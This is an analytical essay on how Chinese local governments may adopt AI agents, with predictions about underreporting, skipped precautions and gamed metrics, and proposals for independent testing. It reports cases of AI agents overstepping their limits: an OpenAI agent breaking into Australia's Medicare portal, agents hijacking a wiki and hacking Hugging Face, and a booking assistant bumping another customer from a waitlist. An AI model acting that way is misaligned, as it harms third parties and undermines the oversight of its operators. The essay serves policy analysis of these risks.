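The enforcement was fast but not thorough. The central agencies asked cities to review fleets that those cities had competed to host, and the public has not seen the results. Reports of the case do not mention a fine for Baidu or a penalty for any official. The freeze also ended before anyone had publicly explained the failure. If the new standard takes effect, regulators will be able to enforce it even after attention to the case fades.

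### Would the same work for software agents?

Central enforcement might work for an agent that one large company runs for millions of people. If such a service failed, many users would notice at once, and regulators would know which company to call. They could also threaten its filing. Doubao and Qwen are services of this kind, and the companies that run them withdrew their customised agents by the date the new measures took effect. In April 2026 the government also used its power over approvals to block the American company Meta from buying Manus, an agent developer, and ordered the companies to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* sees this as a sign that Beijing regards agents as strategically sensitive, but the dispute concerned foreign ownership, not accidents.

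An open-source agent on someone's own computer has none of the three features. If it deletes a folder, perhaps only its owner will know. The owner needed no permit to install it, so regulators have no permit to suspend. Responsibility is also hard to assign. One programmer may have written the agent, another company may supply the model, an engineer may have installed it for 500 yuan, and an employee may have given it access to the firm's files without telling anyone. Meng adds that some service providers now write contracts under which whatever an agent does counts as the user's own act, which leaves the user legally liable.

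Courts may not resolve this in the victim's favour. The Supreme People's Court has taken the view that the provider of a software-based generative AI system is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that more autonomous systems bring a higher duty of care, and that the court is stricter about AI in physical machines. A person hit by a robot may therefore have an easier case than someone whose records an AI agent destroys.

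Some of the central plans could narrow the gap. A national standard announced in June gives agents digital identities, which Cao (2026) compares to identity cards in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. If agents carried these identities whenever they connected to other systems, investigators could more easily trace a harmful action to a developer or owner. Filing and testing in sensitive sectors would let regulators withhold permission, as they could with robotaxis. Both measures depend on people registering their agents, and someone who installs an agent privately has little reason to register it.

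Agents in government offices fall between these cases. The office that runs the agent is easy to identify, and its superiors can order it to switch the agent off without suspending any permit. But the superiors have to hear about the failure first. In Wuhan, passengers and other drivers called the police, but a resident who is wrongly refused may not know that an agent made the decision.

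## Which safety corners are likely to be cut as agents spread?

How local governments have handled factories, cars and coal mines can help predict how they will handle AI agents, but only where agents resemble those earlier cases. The table compares agents with them on five points.

| | Factories | Cars, including robotaxis | Coal mines | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Land, equipment and large loans | A car plant, or a fleet and permits | Mining rights, shafts and machinery | A subscription or a free download |
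| Visibility of failure | Neighbours may see or smell it | Happens on public roads | Happens underground, on company property | Often only an entry in a log |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people nearby | Passengers and other road users | Miners | Residents and customers, who may live anywhere |
| Who can switch it off | The city | The operator, or regulators through permits | The owner or regulators | The user, the office or the supplier, if they notice |
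| Who controls the design | The company, under local inspection | Usually a national company | The owner, under local inspection | A national company designs most of the software, and the local office chooses its tasks |

Agents cost so little that officials can make their own. *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and Peking University, describes a platform in Longgang that gives civil servants the tools to build agents for their own work. 华龙网's *495万个智能体“上岗” AI开始自己干活了* (2026) reports that China had about 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and cites a forecast that the number will grow by more than 150% a year until 2030. That would mean nearly 200 million agents, too many to inspect one by one. But a city that regrets buying an agent can cancel it without being left with debts like those of Xinyu's solar company.

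An agent can harm someone who never chose to use it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, discussed an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. According to ASD (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user got what they had asked for and had little reason to complain.

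Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts argue people can always restrain an agent by limiting its computing power, spending and access, or by shutting it down. Doing so may become harder once an office depends on the agent. Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?* that a government can keep legal authority over a service and still have no practical way to change supplier, because it would have to rewrite software, move data and retrain staff.

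How much a local government controls an agent's design depends on what it buys. A custom-built system gives it the most control, but CAICT and Peking University expect townships and other small offices to use cheap services that a supplier runs for many customers. 新华网 reports that neighbourhood staff in Qiaokou, a district of Wuhan, enter residents' complaints into a Baidu agent, which drafts replies and assigns the work. Even with a ready-made product, the district chooses which work to give the agent.

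Evidence from mines and pollution monitors is more useful for understanding agents than the history of solar and car gluts, because local offices will again hold the records of their own failures. The gluts are a poor guide because agents require much less investment.

### Failures that took weeks or months to come out

On 19 June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare server.

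Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

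Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach to the public on 23 September, 96 days after it happened. Australia had not detected it on its own, according to *人工智能体首次“黑”进政府网站* (文, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised for the intrusion and its handling of the response.

Other OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI employees had known for weeks, but the company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters published the story. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* describes a third case, in which OpenAI took about a week to notice that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

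These cases show that both the operator of an agent and its victim can miss a serious failure, even when the operator is a leading AI company with its own security team. A county office would probably do worse. The delay in contacting Australia also shows that an organisation can be slow to report a failure even without competition for promotion. No Chinese official was involved in these cases, so they are not evidence about the effects of that competition, and the Medicare agent was not a product on sale.

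### Adoption counts will outrun real use

Local governments will probably report many more agents than people regularly use. An official can count an agent on the day an office installs it, but may need months to learn whether it does anything useful. The national target for 2027 does not clearly require anyone to check. Nanshan ended up with unused software modules, and manufacturers claimed subsidies for unfinished electric buses, because the government similarly counted something other than what it wanted.

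AI does bring some companies real benefits. In *智赋制造 提质升级* (2026), the National Bureau of Statistics' survey team in Hefei reports that 44% of 200 local manufacturers had cut costs with AI, by an average of 7.1%. The survey covers all kinds of AI, not just agents. Hefei spent 2.167 billion yuan on AI policies during the 2021–2025 plan. 孙 (2026), in *从场景到组织*, writes that companies have stopped quite a few agent projects because they could not verify the projects' value. CAICT and Peking University found many scattered trials in government at the end of 2025 but little large-scale use.

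Confidence in this prediction is high for government offices and moderate for companies, which usually pay for their agents' tokens and so have a reason to switch off useless ones. Some people in the industry think a wave of agents may disappear within one or two years, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, republished by 华龙网. Auditors from outside a province could test the prediction by randomly sampling the agents the province had counted. The prediction would be wrong if at least 80% of them were still completing real tasks every week six months after launch.

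### Precautions that nobody measures will go first

An office in a hurry will tend to skip work that its superiors do not count. Quanzhou's data bureau, for instance, will probably run the simulated attack that earns it points, but it has less reason to check how its new AI applications behave.

Narrow permissions are probably the easiest precaution to drop. CAICT and Peking University recommend that agents reach other government systems only through a gateway that checks and records every request. Building one takes time and may require several departments to agree on who can see what. An office could get the agent working sooner by giving it a clerk's login, which might let it read every record the clerk can.

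Offices will probably test an agent only once, before launch, if at all. But 孙 reports that agents fail in different ways as suppliers update the underlying models. An agent that handled pension claims correctly in March may make mistakes in June, even though the office has changed nothing.

Software can keep logs automatically, so they are more likely to go unread than to disappear. OpenAI's records revealed the Medicare breach once someone searched them, but that took nearly two months.

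People may approve AI outputs without checking them. Jiaozhou, a city in Shandong, has put a diagnostic system in all its public hospitals and more than 500 village clinics. An article published alongside the Hefei survey reports an agreement rate of 99.95% for the system, or about one disagreement in 2,000 cases. We can't tell from the rate alone whether the system is very good at recognising common illnesses or busy doctors accept its answer because that is quicker.

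Reporting incidents creates work and invites blame, and an office may have no legal duty to report a wrong decision that is not a security incident. Most offices will have little reason to report failures unless their superiors reward reporting or can find out about the failures another way.

Companies also cut some of these corners when they aren't trying to please local officials. According to 孙, one of the main problems with agents in business is the failure to decide in advance which decisions people should make. Companies are likely to take more care where a mistake would be expensive for them. At one industrial platform in Guangzhou, for example, agents judge whether a machine fault is urgent, but maintenance staff make the final decision.

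This prediction warrants only moderate confidence, because nobody has systematically inspected agents in Chinese local government, and Wuxi's draft subsidy policy did require limits on access. Inspectors could test the prediction by comparing similar offices with and without adoption targets. It would be wrong if the five precautions were as common and thorough in the offices with targets as in those without.

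### Safety will improve where an outsider measures it

River pollution fell just upstream of monitoring stations, and automatic air monitors made it harder to report false readings. AI agents will probably become safer unevenly too, mainly where safety is measured. If a province regularly measures how often agents handling benefit claims reject people who qualify, a mayor who wants a good result has a reason to reduce those errors.

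An agent's safety can't be measured with a single number like a pollution reading, but testers could submit invented applications whose correct outcomes they already know. Officials and suppliers would then focus on the kinds of cases tested. If the testers checked only benefit decisions, the agent might still leak applicants' records.

Measured errors will very likely fall, but there is little reason to expect much improvement elsewhere. This prediction would be wrong if agents under regular outside testing improved no faster over two years than similar untested agents. Researchers would have to check the untested group secretly or from old records, because an announced check would also give officials a reason to improve those agents.

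### Reported incidents will cluster below the threshold for blame

China has no public target for accidents involving AI agents like the ceilings it once set on accidental deaths. If superiors introduce one, many reported figures will probably fall just below it. Suppose an incident counts against a mayor once it affects 100 residents, and a faulty update wrongly stops payments to 240 people, 80 in each of three counties. The city could report three separate incidents. It could also blame the clerks who approved the decisions, or describe the repair as routine maintenance.

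A software fault is easier to split into smaller reported incidents than a mine explosion, which happens in one place at one time. Confidence that incidents will cluster just below the threshold should be high if local offices do the counting and the threshold affects careers. It should be much lower if a supplier's records go automatically to an outside regulator. A smooth spread of incidents across the threshold would count strongly against the prediction, but researchers would need at least a few hundred reports to see the pattern.

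### A visible failure will bring a sharp halt and then a return

If an agent fails publicly, the authorities will probably stop similar systems quickly and let them return within a year, as happened with the robotaxi freeze. The response to OpenClaw in 2026 was a milder example. State-owned companies and several schools banned it, according to CFR, but about two months later central regulators encouraged wider use of agents in the Agent Opinions. Regulators want to stop a visible danger, but the target of more than 90% adoption by 2030 gives them a reason to let the systems return.

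A suspended agent's return to service is more certain than the suspension itself. Regulators can easily suspend one company's product, but they may hesitate to switch off an agent that handles every call to a city's hotline. As offices come to depend on agents, suspensions may become narrower, perhaps stopping payments but not enquiries. A suspension of more than a year after a widely reported failure would count against the prediction, as would a decision to keep the system off until investigators had published the cause and checked the repair.

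### The case for expecting caution

Officials may prove too careful with agents. The party has spent 2026 punishing vanity projects, and its new rules can hold leaders accountable for life. By August the central authorities had publicised ten cases of formalism that year, according to 新华网. Qinghai now checks new official documents against 35 questions, up from 13, including whether they rank people too often or encourage vanity projects. In the first half of the year, inspectors in Shenyang made unannounced visits to more than 90 local offices and project sites and found 29 early signs of trouble. CAICT notes that central rules also warn against showy projects in government services.

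Tight budgets are another restraint. Nanning's invented land revenue and Xiaoshan's hidden debts suggest that some local governments have little money for experiments. A poor county will probably buy a standard service, whose supplier may protect residents better than the county could. If a national company restricts its agents' permissions by default, even a careless office gets that protection. The company can also correct a fault for all its customers at once.

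These are strong reasons to expect fewer reckless purchases than in the solar boom, and the prediction that precautions will be neglected may be too pessimistic. But officials are still under pressure to hurry. In January 2026 People's Daily wrote that some places still had unrealistic demands, escalating targets and frequent evaluations. Chongqing's AI plan, issued in July during the campaign against vanity projects, sets numerical targets for adoption and industry size, while its safety goal is a "basically" complete regulatory system.

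An office short of money may also cut testing rather than cancel the launch. Even when a supplier builds the agent, the local office still decides which records to connect and whether a clerk has time to read a case before approving it. Fear of blame makes officials more careful before they buy an agent but more secretive after it fails, which strengthens the prediction that failures will be underreported.

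### Testing by someone the city does not pay

The best-supported change is to have outsiders test agents and include the results in leaders' evaluations. The Agent Opinions already encourage third-party testing and call for different bodies to accept one another's certificates. Shared certificates would save suppliers from repeating the same test in every city, but could also let them choose the most lenient tester. The province or the central government should therefore choose and pay the testers. It should also ban them from selling AI systems to the places they test. The environment ministry did not impose a similar ban on its air-monitoring companies.

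Testing can miss many errors. If an agent handles 300 randomly chosen test cases without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 1%. In a city where it decides 100,000 cases a year, that could still mean up to 1,000 wrong decisions. Larger tests cost more, and testers would have to repeat them after major model updates. They would also delay useful systems, and poor counties would need help paying for the tests.

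Local governments could also move some supervision to offices with the right staff. Lirang, a town in Chongqing, used to monitor waste water from its fish ponds without the necessary specialists. The district's agriculture and environment bureaus now do this work with the town. A similar arrangement for supervising agents would spare townships a job they cannot do well, though district staff would be further from the residents affected.

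### Protecting people who report failures

Clerks, engineers and residents need a way to report failures to someone outside the local government without facing retaliation. An office that promptly reports its own mistake should face a lighter penalty than one that hides a mistake. Provinces should not rank cities by the number of reports, because that would make cities that report honestly look more dangerous than those that don't.

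Leniency alone could discourage prevention. Suppose again that promotion is worth 10 to a mayor, and an accident has just happened. Hiding it takes effort worth 0.5 and leaves a one-in-three chance that superiors find out and cancel the promotion, so the expected loss from hiding it is about 3.8. The mayor will report the accident only if the penalty for reporting is lower than that. But with a penalty that low, inspections that reduce the risk of an accident from 30% to 10% save the mayor less than 0.8, so the mayor will not pay for them if they cost 1.5.

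Better detection helps with both problems. If superiors discover 80% of hidden accidents, a mayor who hides one can expect to lose 8.5. The province can then set the penalty for a reported accident at 8, and the mayor will still report it. Inspections then save 1.6, enough to make them worthwhile. Protecting people who report failures would improve detection, but investigators would have to deal with trivial and malicious reports, and some careless officials would get off lightly.

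### Credit for results instead of installations

Superiors could reward results that an outsider has checked, such as correct decisions or shorter waits, instead of giving points for each installed agent. A mayor would then gain nothing from an agent that nobody used. The Hefei survey is a modest step in this direction, because a team from the national statistics bureau asked companies about their savings as well as their technology. But the companies reported their own savings, so superiors would need to check a sample before using such figures in evaluations.

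Verified results take longer to appear, so they appeal less to a leader who may move within a few years. A province could give part of the credit later, even after the leader has left, but it would have to work out how much the successor contributed. Officials might also choose easy tasks, such as answering questions about opening hours, and avoid harder ones that would help residents more.

All three changes could add to the paperwork the party is trying to reduce. The People's Daily article also criticised excessive record-keeping, and an official who has to photograph every safety check may spend less time checking. Automatic logs and small random samples would take less staff time than monthly forms, but someone would still have to read the logs.
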